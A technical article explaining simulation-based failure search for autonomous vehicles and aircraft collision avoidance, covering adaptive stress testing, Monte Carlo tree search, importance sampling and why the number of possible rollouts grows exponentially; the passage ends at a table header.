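# Searching for rare failures in simulation: why the number of possible rollouts grows exponentially, and how generalising across initial conditions helps

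## Failure search in simulation: the terms and the basic formulation

Developers of self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance software and other autonomous systems do much of their safety testing in simulation, where a crash harms nobody and a computer can run situations faster than real time. Part of that testing is a search for failures, which are sequences of events that end in an outcome the system must never allow, such as a collision. A common small example is a car approaching a crosswalk on a neighbourhood road with one lane in each direction while a pedestrian tries to cross.

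Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, let the simulated pedestrian move in any direction at any moment. Real pedestrians do not keep to straight lines, and a failure may depend on an odd path that leads through a blind spot of the car's sensors or causes the car to make a bad manoeuvre. A tester could save computation by assuming that the pedestrian walks straight across and running the simulation a few thousand times at different walking speeds, but they argue that this would compromise safety. Letting the pedestrian move freely makes the number of possible simulation runs grow exponentially.

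### The parts of a simulated test

The system under test is the controller, vehicle or agent whose failures the tester is looking for. In the crosswalk example, it is the software that drives the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) set up the original version of this test using a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. The modified model treats the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car stops at the crosswalk but ignores anyone who is not yet in the road. The researchers admit that this is not a safe driver; they wanted to see whether a search would find the weakness.

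A rollout is one complete simulation run. It starts from an initial condition, which is everything the tester sets before the first time step. Koren and Kochenderfer used five numbers: two coordinates for the pedestrian's position, one for the car's, and the speed of each. A car that starts 30 metres from the crosswalk may meet the pedestrian quite differently from one that starts 40 metres away, and a tester cares about both distances and everything in between. The rollout ends at a collision or at the horizon, the maximum number of time steps, which they set to 50.

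During the rollout the tester controls a disturbance at each time step. Here a disturbance consists of six numbers. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration, and four add errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The search thus covers human behaviour and faulty sensing together, and can combine a small surprise in one with a small error in the other. (Some papers call a disturbance an "environment action".)

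Without further limits, the tester could make the pedestrian accelerate faster than any human can. A disturbance model prevents or at least penalises this. It is a probability distribution that gives the probability of each disturbance in reality. Koren and colleagues chose a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, so on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensor readings are correct. They gave acceleration along the pedestrian's path a larger spread than sideways acceleration, so the pedestrian mostly crosses the street and drifts only a little.

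Most searches treat the simulator, or at least the system under test, as a black box that the tester can run but not inspect. Often the tester has no choice. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system that they received as compiled software with a hidden internal state. A black-box search needs only three commands from the simulator: one to reset it to an initial condition, one to advance it by a time step and return the likelihood of that step and whether a failure has occurred, and one to check whether the rollout is over. If the disturbances account for all the randomness in the simulation, the same sequence of disturbances from the same initial condition reproduces the rollout exactly, so an engineer can replay any failure the search finds.

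A black-box search cannot practically prove that no failure exists. When it finds nothing, the tester only has grounds for more confidence in the system. Formal verification, which reasons about a mathematical model of the system, can in principle provide such a proof, but it is hard to apply to large systems.

### Three goals

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. We write τ for the whole sequence of disturbances in one rollout and p(τ) for its probability under the disturbance model.

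- Falsification: find any τ that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: among all τ that make the system fail, find the one with the highest p(τ).
- Failure probability estimation: compute the chance that a τ drawn at random from p makes the system fail.

A developer testing a car in traffic learns little from falsification alone, because some collisions are unavoidable. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. Koren (2021), in *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, concludes that in large and complex environments a tester can almost always force a failure. So the developer already knows that a crash can happen, and needs to learn which crashes are likely and how often crashes happen.

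Regulators have a similar need. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system poses "no unreasonable risk" and drives at least as well as a competent human. A system could meet both requirements and still have some collisions. Comparing it with a human driver therefore requires a failure rate, which can be very low. Koren mentions proposals that self-driving cars should crash no more than once in a billion miles.

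Finding the most likely failure is also useful because it shows an engineer what to repair first. But a likely failure may not be the system's fault, so someone still has to check what caused it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that, in practice, a search for likely failures still tends to end in unavoidable ones and to find the same kind repeatedly. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran 300 rollouts of a commercial truck planner, with disturbances from a generative model they had trained to produce failures. Nine rollouts ended in a collision. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

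### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding the most likely failure. Its problem statement is short. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the disturbances in a rollout, and let p(xₜ | sₜ) be the probability of disturbance xₜ when the simulation is in state sₜ. Then:

maximise p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · … · p(xₙ | sₙ)

subject to the rollout ending in a failure state.

AST treats this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a chain of decisions. At each step an agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The process then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In AST the agent is an adversary whose actions are the disturbances, and the car under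 test is part of the adversary's environment.

Reinforcement learning is a family of algorithms that find good policies by trial and error. They run many rollouts, record which actions led to high total reward, and change the policy to favour those actions. They suit black-box simulators because they only need to run the simulator and don't need its equations.

What the adversary learns depends entirely on the reward. AST gives a reward of one of three kinds:

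- 0, if the rollout has reached a failure;
- −α − β · d, if the rollout has reached the horizon without a failure;
- log p(xₜ | sₜ), at every other step.

Here α is a large positive number and d measures how far the rollout was from a failure, for instance the distance between car and pedestrian. Koren and colleagues set α to 10,000 and β to 1,000. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so each disturbance adds a penalty, small for an ordinary disturbance and large for an unlikely one. Warner and colleagues used the same three cases for the truck in 2026, with d as the smallest distance to the other vehicle during the rollout.

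A small invented example shows why summing these costs ranks failures by likelihood. Suppose the horizon is three steps, and at each step the pedestrian can keep pace (probability 0.80), speed up (0.15) or lunge forward (0.05). Suppose the car hits the pedestrian in rollouts A, B and C below, but not in D. The example uses natural logarithms and omits the distance term.

| Rollout | Disturbances | Product of probabilities | Sum of logarithms | Final reward | Total |
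|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | keep pace, speed up, speed up | 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.018 | −4.02 | 0 | −4.02 |
| B | keep pace, keep pace, lunge | 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.032 | −3.44 | 0 | −3.44 |
| C | lunge, lunge, lunge | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 | −8.99 | 0 | −8.99 |
| D | keep pace, keep pace, keep pace | 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.512 | −0.67 | −10,000 | −10,000.67 |

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number has a larger logarithm, so the three collisions rank in the same order by total reward as by probability: B, then A, then C. B ranks above A even though it contains a lunge, the least likely single disturbance, because its other two steps are so ordinary. D is by far the most probable of the four rollouts, but it has by far the lowest total because it doesn't end in a collision. With α this large, even the least probable collision scores higher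 than a safe crossing, so the reward encourages the adversary to find a collision first and then make it more plausible.

The distance term matters early in training, when nearly every rollout misses. Without it, all misses would receive about the same penalty, and the algorithm would have little to distinguish a near miss from a wide one. Lee and colleagues also weight later rewards the same as earlier ones. Many applications of reinforcement learning discount later rewards, but here a discount would penalise late disturbances less than equally unlikely early ones, and the total would no longer match the log-probability of the rollout.

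Implementations depart from the formula in ways that can affect how failures are ranked. For the crosswalk, Koren and colleagues replaced the log-probability with a penalty of log(1 + M) per step, and Koren and Kochenderfer used a penalty of M. M is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single number is how many standard deviations it lies from its average. Both penalties rise as a disturbance becomes less likely, but the log-probability of a Gaussian falls with the square of M. Under a Gaussian, a rollout with three disturbances at one standard deviation each is about 20 times as likely as a rollout with one at three standard deviations and two at zero. A penalty of M rates the two as equal, and a penalty of log(1 + M) gives the less likely rollout the smaller total, 1.39 against 2.08. An adversary trained on such a reward will tend to favour plausible failures, but the failure it scores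 highest may not be the most likely one.

Even with the exact reward, reinforcement learning may settle on a likely failure and miss a more likely one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) acknowledges this weakness. It also points out that if the search does find the most likely failure, its probability is an upper bound on that of any other single failure. A thousand different failures, each somewhat less likely, can still add up to a much larger risk, and measuring that total requires estimating the overall probability of failure.

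### Estimating the failure probability

The direct way is Monte Carlo testing: run rollouts with disturbances drawn at random from the disturbance model and count the failures. If the system fails once in a million rollouts, a million rollouts will produce one failure on average, which is a poor basis for an estimate. Importance sampling draws the rollouts from an altered distribution q, the proposal distribution, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the alteration. With N rollouts τ₁, …, τ_N drawn from q, the estimate is

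P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · Σ [p(τᵢ) / q(τᵢ)] · F(τᵢ),

where F(τᵢ) is 1 if rollout i fails and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q is the weight. If q makes a certain crash a thousand times as frequent as it is in reality, each occurrence counts for a thousandth. The proposal must give some probability to every failure that can occur under p, and a badly chosen one yields a few enormous weights that swamp the rest.

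AST by itself does not do this reweighting. If its adversary causes a collision in nine out of ten rollouts, we learn that it can cause collisions, but the 90% rate is not an estimate of how often the car would crash on the road.

### The simulator and the disturbance model

All of these methods take the simulator and the disturbance model as given, so their results are only as good as both. Even small errors can matter. If the pedestrian in the table lunges with probability 0.02 instead of 0.05, and keeps pace with probability 0.83, the probability of rollout B drops to about 0.014 while that of A rises to about 0.019, and a different collision becomes the most likely failure. The problem is worst where data are scarce, because rare failures often depend on disturbances that have rarely been observed. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a real pedestrian's movements may depend on where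 the car is and on whether the pedestrian is paying attention, but their Gaussian model includes neither.

For the truck, Warner and colleagues instead wrote the disturbance model as a requirement, because measuring the true noise of a vehicle's sensors is expensive and the result holds for only one hardware configuration. The requirement sets a maximum standard deviation, growing with distance, for errors in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. A sensor that meets it should then be at least as safe as the simulated one. This seems a sensible way to avoid the measurement, but it limits only the typical size of the errors, not their pattern over time. A real sensor whose small errors are all in the same direction for several seconds could be more dangerous than the size of those errors suggests, and a model centred on zero would assign that sequence a very low probability.

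The same difficulty applies to everything else in the simulated scene, from the truck's brakes to the behaviour of other drivers. UN News (2026) reported that the new UN regulations require manufacturers' virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria. Warner and colleagues state that they have not yet explored the gap between simulation and reality for the truck planner.

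## Why the number of possible rollouts grows exponentially

To be certain of finding every failure, a tester could try to run every possible rollout. There are infinitely many, because accelerations and sensor errors vary continuously. The tester can make the number finite by restricting each quantity to a few values, such as one low and one high, and then count the combinations.

### The count

Suppose each actor contributes d disturbance numbers per time step, the scene has n actors, and each number can take b values. A single time step then offers b^(d·n) different disturbances. Each of these can precede any of the b^(d·n) disturbances at the next step, so two steps give b^(2·d·n) sequences, and T steps give

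number of disturbance sequences = b^(d·n·T).

The crosswalk test has one pedestrian and six numbers per step for 50 steps, which makes 300 numbers. If each number can take only two values, there are 2^300 possible sequences, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that ran a billion rollouts per second would need about 6 × 10^73 years to run them all. Adding a second pedestrian, with its own accelerations and measurement errors, raises the total to 600 numbers and the number of possible sequences to 2^600, or about 4 × 10^180.

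The number of actors and the horizon are both in the exponent, so doubling either one squares the count. Corso and colleagues consider this growth with the horizon the biggest drawback of methods that optimise a whole disturbance sequence at once. A finer grid is expensive too. With three values per number instead of two, the crosswalk has about 10^143 sequences. (The formula overstates the number of distinct rollouts a little. If a collision ends the rollout at step 20, all sequences with the same first 20 disturbances produce the same rollout.)

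Initial conditions multiply the number of possible rollouts again. With k initial-condition variables and b bins for each, the factor is b^k. The crosswalk has five such variables, so the factor is 32 with two bins per variable, 243 with three and 100,000 with ten.

A directed search such as AST doesn't try all 2^300 disturbance sequences, but it has to start again for each initial condition. If each search takes an hour to find a likely failure, 100,000 cells take more than 11 years of computing. A coarser division saves time but groups very different situations together. With two bins per variable, one cell of the crosswalk test includes both a pedestrian standing still and one walking at almost 1 metre per second. Koren and Kochenderfer, who ran separate searches from the centres of the 32 cells, call such a rough division unsafe and consider three bins hardly better. The most likely collision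 they found did not start from any of the 32 centres.

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the term "curse of dimensionality" for this kind of growth, where dimensionality means the number of quantities that can vary.

### Rarity is a separate difficulty

Monte Carlo testing avoids the grid altogether. Let p be the probability that a rollout drawn from the disturbance model fails. The probability that N independent rollouts all pass is (1 − p)^N, which for small p is close to e^(−pN). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 0.05, so

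N ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p.

If p is 10^−4, the tester needs about 30,000 rollouts. At one second each, they take a little over eight hours. If p is 10^−8, the tester needs 300 million, which take nine and a half years on one machine.

The formula does not contain d, n or T. Adding a second pedestrian makes each rollout slower to compute, but Monte Carlo testing needs more rollouts only if the extra pedestrian makes failures rarer. Doubling the horizon from 50 to 100 steps squares the number of possible sequences, but it cannot increase the number of Monte Carlo rollouts needed, because any rollout that fails within 50 steps also fails within 100.

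By the same rule, after N rollouts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below 3/N. This arithmetic also applies to road testing, with miles in place of rollouts, and doesn't depend on dividing the road into a grid. Kalra and Paddock concluded in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, which matches 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^−8.

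A safety target determines how much testing is needed. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of 10^−9 per flight hour for aircraft and 10^−4 per item for robots that handle objects. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need 3 billion flight hours without failure to meet the first threshold and 30,000 items without failure to meet the second.

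These are minimum figures. Running 3/p rollouts produces three failures on average, too few to measure the failure rate well. Measuring it with a standard error of about 10% takes roughly 100 failures, and so 100/p rollouts, or 10 billion when p is 10^−8. Looser statistical bounds require even more. Corso and colleagues quote Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. At p = 10^−4, it requires about 184 million failure-free rollouts, compared with 30,000 under the 3/p rule. The 3/p rule requires far fewer because it uses the exact probability that a series of rollouts contains no failures.

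Unlike Monte Carlo testing, grid search requires a huge number of rollouts even when failures are common. If half of all crosswalk rollouts ended in a collision, Monte Carlo testing would find one after two attempts on average. But a tester using grid search to find the most likely collision, or to check that a repair had removed all collisions, would still have to try 2^300 sequences.

He and colleagues classify problems by how many variables they involve and how rare the important events are. Balancing a pole on a cart involves few variables and no rare events. The board game Go has an enormous number of positions, but a program learns something from almost every game. Dangerous events are rare on offshore platforms, but engineers can calculate the system's behaviour analytically. The safety of self-driving cars involves both many variables and rare events.

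A directed search has to cope with both rarity and dimensionality. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, call the two problems "completely different", but also describe how each undermines the usual remedy for the other. Deep reinforcement learning handles many variables well, and it updates the policy by averaging the changes calculated from individual rollouts. If one rollout in a million contains useful information, the others add noise but contribute nothing on average. Under a simplifying independence assumption, Liu and Feng calculate that the variance of this average is then at least a million times what it would be if the algorithm could set the uninformative contributions to zero. Their analysis concerns training the car, but the same arithmetic should apply to an adversary early in training, when hardly any of its rollouts come near a collision. The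 distance term in the AST reward eases this problem. Importance sampling, a standard remedy for rarity, has the opposite weakness, because the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

How much the number of possible rollouts matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. To prove that no rollout fails, the tester has to account for every sequence, either one at a time or through a mathematical argument that covers them all. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) gave up on that goal in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, partly because correct behaviour is hard to define. For example, they ask whether it is "correct" for a car to run a red light when an out-of-control truck is approaching from behind. They instead estimate the probability that a measure of safety falls below a threshold in normal traffic. Similarly,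 He and colleagues argue for replacing a proof that covers every scenario with a proof that the failure rate lies below a stated limit.

### Constraining the other actors

Testers often avoid this exponential growth by limiting how many other actors are in the scene and what they can do, as Koren and colleagues describe in their paper on the AST formulation. A pedestrian who walks straight across at a constant speed, in front of a car with perfect sensors, is described by one number instead of 300. In the crosswalk test, that speed is already one of the five initial-condition variables, so a complete grid with ten values per variable has 100,000 rollouts, which take a little more than a day at one per second.

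Most of this reduction comes from assuming perfect sensing, which eliminates 200 numbers, while the straight path eliminates the 100 accelerations. A tester who fixes the path but keeps the sensor errors still has 2^200 sequences, about 10^60.

The simplification removes any failure that depends on the pedestrian changing their mind. Because the car in the crosswalk test ignores anyone outside the road, a pedestrian could step into the road, step back so that the car starts moving again, and then step out in front of it. A constant walking speed cannot produce that sequence. Assuming perfect sensors also rules out a run of small errors that makes someone at the edge of the road appear to be still on the pavement. If the tester leaves out a second pedestrian, the test cannot include a car that swerves around one person and hits another. Koren and Kochenderfer point out that even unlikely collisions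 matter, because a fleet of self-driving cars will cover so many miles.

Constrained tests are still useful for comparing two versions of the same software, although they are weak evidence that either version is safe. A developer can run the same 100,000 rollouts on every new version and plot the collisions against the car's speed and starting distance. If collisions used to begin at 12 metres per second and now begin at 11, something has got worse. A free search returns 300 numbers for each failure, and an engineer has to work out which of them mattered. The constrained grid also needs no disturbance model, which is often the least certain part of a test for rare behaviour.

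A milder constraint is to hold each disturbance constant for several steps. If the crosswalk adversary can change its disturbance only once every ten steps, 30 numbers remain to be chosen, and with two possible values for each there are about a billion sequences. This excludes failures that need quicker changes, and a tester may not know in advance how quick the changes must be. Corso and colleagues describe a method by Aerts and colleagues that adjusts the time resolution during the search, because how fast a disturbance varies affects whether some systems fail.

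### Why a search can need far fewer simulations

The count depends partly on how the tester sets up the simulation. If the tester halves the time step, 50 steps become 100 and the count squares, even though the street, the pedestrian and the software haven't changed. So 2^300 doesn't measure how many different things can happen at the crosswalk.

Many sequences lead to the same situation. Suppose the pedestrian can only accelerate forwards or backwards along the crossing, by the same amount at each step. Over 50 steps there are 2^50 sequences, about 10^15. The pedestrian's final speed depends only on how many accelerations were forwards, so it has 51 possible values. The final position also depends on their order, because an early acceleration has longer to act, but it has only 1,276 possible values. The sequences therefore end in at most about 65,000 combinations of speed and position. If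 the car's software stores nothing about the past, a tester who knows the present speeds and positions can ignore how the pedestrian got there. The later work on vehicles at an intersection relies on this Markov property.

Similar rollouts also tend to have similar outcomes. A slightly larger acceleration at one step may put the pedestrian a few centimetres further along, and usually the car behaves as before. Whether a modest sample can therefore represent all the rollouts near it depends on how much the tester knows. Liu and Feng consider a function that is Lipschitz, which means that its value cannot change faster than some fixed rate as its inputs change. If the tester knows nothing else about a function of D variables, finding its maximum to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^D evaluations on a grid. For ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 evaluations with five variables and 10^300 with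 300. This kind of smoothness is enough to justify a finite grid, but its size still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The car's response may not be that smooth, since software that brakes for a pedestrian just inside the road may not brake for one just outside it.

Counting only the probable sequences gives a much larger reduction. Suppose each of the 300 numbers is either ordinary, with probability 0.99, or unusual, with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A rollout then has three unusual values on average. Sequences with ten or fewer unusual values account for more than 99.9% of the probability. There are about 1.4 × 10^18 of them, which is still too many to run but less than one part in 10^72 of the full count. Monte Carlo testing benefits automatically because it draws sequences in proportion to their probability. Someone looking for a failure with a probability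 of 10^−8 benefits less, because every sequence that causes it could be among those left out, which together have a probability of less than 0.1%.

Failures may also depend on only a few combinations of the 300 numbers. For example, a certain kind of collision might depend only on how far the pedestrian has moved and how far off the car's estimate of that position is, at the last moment when braking would help. A tester who knew these two combinations could try ten values of each in 100 rollouts. With a black-box system, the tester usually has to discover the combinations from failures already found, as Warner and colleagues tried to do for the truck planner. Some systems may not have such a simple pattern, and a search that assumes one may miss other kinds of failure.

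### What a search can exploit

To be efficient, a search must use what it learns from one rollout to predict others, which requires some regularity in the problem. One approach is to measure how close a safe rollout came to failing, as the distance term in AST does. This helps when a small change to the disturbances in a near miss would cause a collision. It can also mislead the search. For example, a pedestrian may pass just behind the car, but further small changes may never produce a crash.

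A search can also reuse parts of earlier rollouts. Path-planning methods build a tree of simulated situations and extend it from promising branches, so they can try a different 31st step without repeating the first 30. The simulator must be able to return to a saved state or replay the disturbances that led to it. The tree may also become too large when the horizon is long.

With reinforcement learning, the adversary learns one policy that it applies at every time step, instead of choosing 300 separate numbers. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, similarly build a proposal distribution for one time step rather than for a whole rollout. The policy may be a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights, far more than the 300 numbers it replaces. The gain comes from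 sharing those weights across time steps and situations, so that what the adversary learns at step 12 of one rollout can improve its choices at step 35 of another.

Working with situations instead of sequences also helps a tester decide when to stop. One measure of coverage, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball that fits in the space of possibilities without containing a tested point. With 300 variables, dispersion is of little use because any feasible sample leaves enormous gaps. A situation described by the positions and speeds of one car and one pedestrian has only a handful of variables, whatever the horizon. But many combinations of these may be unreachable from the starting point, so coverage may level off far below 100% however long testing continues. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy by Esposito and colleagues, which is to stop when new points add little coverage. A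 tester who follows this rule may still stop before reaching a rare situation that needs an unusual series of disturbances.

Koren and Kochenderfer expected that slightly different starting positions would need similar disturbances to cause a failure, because the simulation models a physical street. If they are right, training one adversary on many starting positions should take far fewer rollouts than training a new one for each cell. Their expectation is least likely to hold where a small change in starting position changes how the car behaves, for instance whether it brakes or drives on.

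## One search for each initial condition: aircraft encounters and a pedestrian crossing

In the first tests that used adaptive stress testing, the tester fixed the initial condition (the starting positions and speeds), searched for a failure from there, and then began from scratch with the next one. Researchers used this method on an aircraft collision avoidance system in 2015 and on the pedestrian crossing in 2018.

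### The aircraft system

Large airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks possible, tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. Regulators currently require the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which entered service in 1993 and relies on a large set of hand-written rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X, whose designers computed its advice from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate of mid-air collisions for large jets at about one in 650 million flight hours.

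In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues searched for encounters in which the prototype ACAS X would fail. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The simulator advanced one second at a time for up to 50 steps. At each step, the disturbance set how each pilot changed speed, climb rate and turn rate. When ACAS X issued its first advisory in an encounter, the simulated pilot carried on as before for five seconds and then followed the vertical instruction exactly, while speed and turns still varied at random. For later advisories, the delay was three seconds. The sensors had no noise, so every failure came from how the pilots flew and how ACAS X responded.

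### One random seed per step

Because the ACAS X software hides its internal state, a tester can't save a situation and return to it later to try something else.

Lee and colleagues solved the problem by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, which fully determines them. In their method, the adversary picks one seed at each time step, and the simulator uses it to draw all of that step's disturbances from the disturbance model. The same seeds always produce the same rollout, so the tester can return to the situation after step 30 by resetting the simulator and replaying the first 30 seeds.

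The tester therefore only needs to set the seed, and doesn't have to find and control every random quantity in a large simulator. If the adversary picks seeds uniformly at random, the disturbances also follow the probabilities in the disturbance model.

The disadvantage is that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated behaviour. One seed may make a pilot turn sharply left, while the next number up makes the same pilot climb steadily. The search therefore can't refine a seed that nearly caused a failure by adjusting it slightly. It can only record which seeds worked well and draw new ones.

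### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps this record in the form of a tree. The root is the initial condition, each branch is a seed, and each node is the situation that a particular sequence of seeds leads to. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the root, follow branches that are already in the tree. At each node, choose the seed with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n), where Q is the average reward that followed when the search chose this seed here before, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has chosen this seed there, and c is a constant.
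2. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it.
3. From there, pick seeds at random until the rollout ends in a failure or reaches the horizon. (Papers on tree search call only this part the "rollout".)
4. Use the rewards from the run to update the averages along the path.

The square-root term is large for seeds the search has rarely tried, so the algorithm doesn't settle too early on the first seed that does well.

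A node has far more possible seeds than the search can try. Without a limit, the algorithm would draw a new seed at every visit and never return to a promising one, so the search would be little better than random sampling. Progressive widening allows a new seed at a node only while the number already tried there is below k·N^α, where N is the number of visits to the node. Lee and colleagues chose k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000, when the search has tried each seed about six times on average.

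The distance term in the AST reward also comes from this study. The first version of the reward gave minus infinity to every rollout without an NMAC, which Lee and colleagues point out made the search largely random sampling.

Later tests kept parts of this design. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) also applies progressive widening to seeds, because there are infinitely many of them. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) used tree search to cause crashes in simulated Hong Kong traffic, and succeeded in 85% of 2,000 runs. The search needs no seeds because the simulator can save and restore its state. It chooses one vehicle's steering and acceleration directly, from a short list of values.

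### What the aircraft searches found

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew initial conditions from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar recordings of the whole US airspace. They aimed for initial conditions that were realistic but likely to lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). For three aircraft, they used a simpler arrangement in which the aircraft started equally spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. They kept each initial condition fixed for the whole search.

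The searches found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These figures are not failure probabilities, because the pilot actions that led to the NMACs may be extraordinarily unlikely. For the 82 two-aircraft encounters without an NMAC, the tester can't tell whether the search was too short or no NMAC is possible from that initial condition. The two figures also aren't a fair measure of how much harder three-aircraft encounters are, because the initial conditions came from different models and the three-aircraft searches ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 2,000.

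Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one example, ACAS X instructed the lower aircraft to descend and the higher one to climb, but they crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots reacted. When the pilots obeyed, they flew back towards each other. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilots' second delay left too little time to recover. In other cases, a pilot suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft just before passing it. Lee and colleagues consider such manoeuvres even less likely than their model implied, because real pilots would already have received a warning about nearby traffic.

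The most useful failure came from the three-aircraft searches. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, each can receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally only one aircraft receives them, and it stays level while the others fly around it. In the failure, all three received contradictory messages and then instructions to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer horizontally without separating vertically. The development team already knew of this problem, but the search found it without any information about the coordination logic, which is good evidence that the method can find design faults as well as reckless flying.

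### Comparison with random sampling

Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters. They gave both methods the same computing time, up to about 2,500 seconds, instead of the same number of rollouts, because tree search does extra work between simulations. Tree search found more NMACs as the computing time increased, while random sampling found none.

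This shows that tree search is much better at finding a failure from a given start. It is weaker evidence for spending the time on 100 long searches, because random testing can vary the start. In their 2018 paper, Lee and colleagues cite an evaluation of a later ACAS X prototype on almost 6 million encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model, which estimated the probability of an NMAC at about 1.7 × 10^−4. Each iteration of the algorithm, as that paper describes it, is one rollout, so 100 searches of 2,000 iterations make 200,000 rollouts. At that probability, 200,000 random rollouts, each from a fresh start, would contain about 35 NMACs.

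The real number might well be lower. Safety evaluations of ACAS X include sensor noise, which the searches left out, and the prototypes were different. Or a few starts may account for most of the risk, and the sample of 100 may have happened to contain none of them. In that case, a tester would want to identify the dangerous starts before searching any in depth.

Fixing the initial condition also affects what "most likely failure" means. The total reward includes the probability of each disturbance but not of the initial condition, so it can only properly rank failures that start from the same one. A plausible series of manoeuvres from a very odd start can score better than a slightly strange series from an ordinary start. Lee and colleagues describe an NMAC in which the aircraft were initially heading apart but turning towards each other, and they were unsure how two aircraft would get into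 that position.

### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

The 2018 paper adds a search for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't. It runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one with each system, and gives both the same seeds, so the flights are identical until the two systems give different advice. The reward favours an NMAC in the ACAS X copy and a wide separation in the TCAS copy.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starts and kept the ten best rollouts from each. Of these 27,000 rollouts, 28 contained an NMAC, from ten different starts. When they reversed the search to find encounters in which TCAS fails and ACAS X doesn't, they found 39 NMACs from 22 starts.

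They emphasise that 39 is about 39% more than 28. The number of starts is probably a better guide, since several rollouts from one start are likely to be variations on the same failure, and the search found TCAS failures from more than twice as many starts. But both counts include only failures that a search could find. The evidence on how often each system fails comes from the random evaluations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of an NMAC by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

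ACAS X avoids many unnecessary alerts because it tends to warn later than TCAS, but the comparison also showed that the later warning left too little time in some encounters with very fast climbs or descents. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the search results were part of the case for certifying it.

### The pedestrian crossing in 2018

Koren and colleagues were the first to use AST on a self-driving car. They reused the tree search from the aircraft work, including the seeds, and compared it with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network was feed-forward, so it had no memory of earlier steps. It calculated a mean for each disturbance number from each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. The simulator then drew the actual disturbance from a Gaussian around those means. Training adjusted both the means and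 the spread.

The network had an advantage over tree search because it could read the state of the simulation, while tree search had only the history of its own seeds.

Koren and colleagues tried three set-ups, each with a horizon of 100 steps. In the first two, a single pedestrian walks towards the road at 1.4 metres per second, starting either 2 or 4 metres from the middle of the nearer lane. The third keeps the pedestrian who starts at 2 metres and adds a second, who starts 5 metres away on the opposite side and walks the other way. They measured computation in simulator steps, because running the simulator took most of the computing time.

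| Set-up | Steps, tree search | Steps, network | Reward, tree search | Reward, tree search, without noise penalty | Reward, network |
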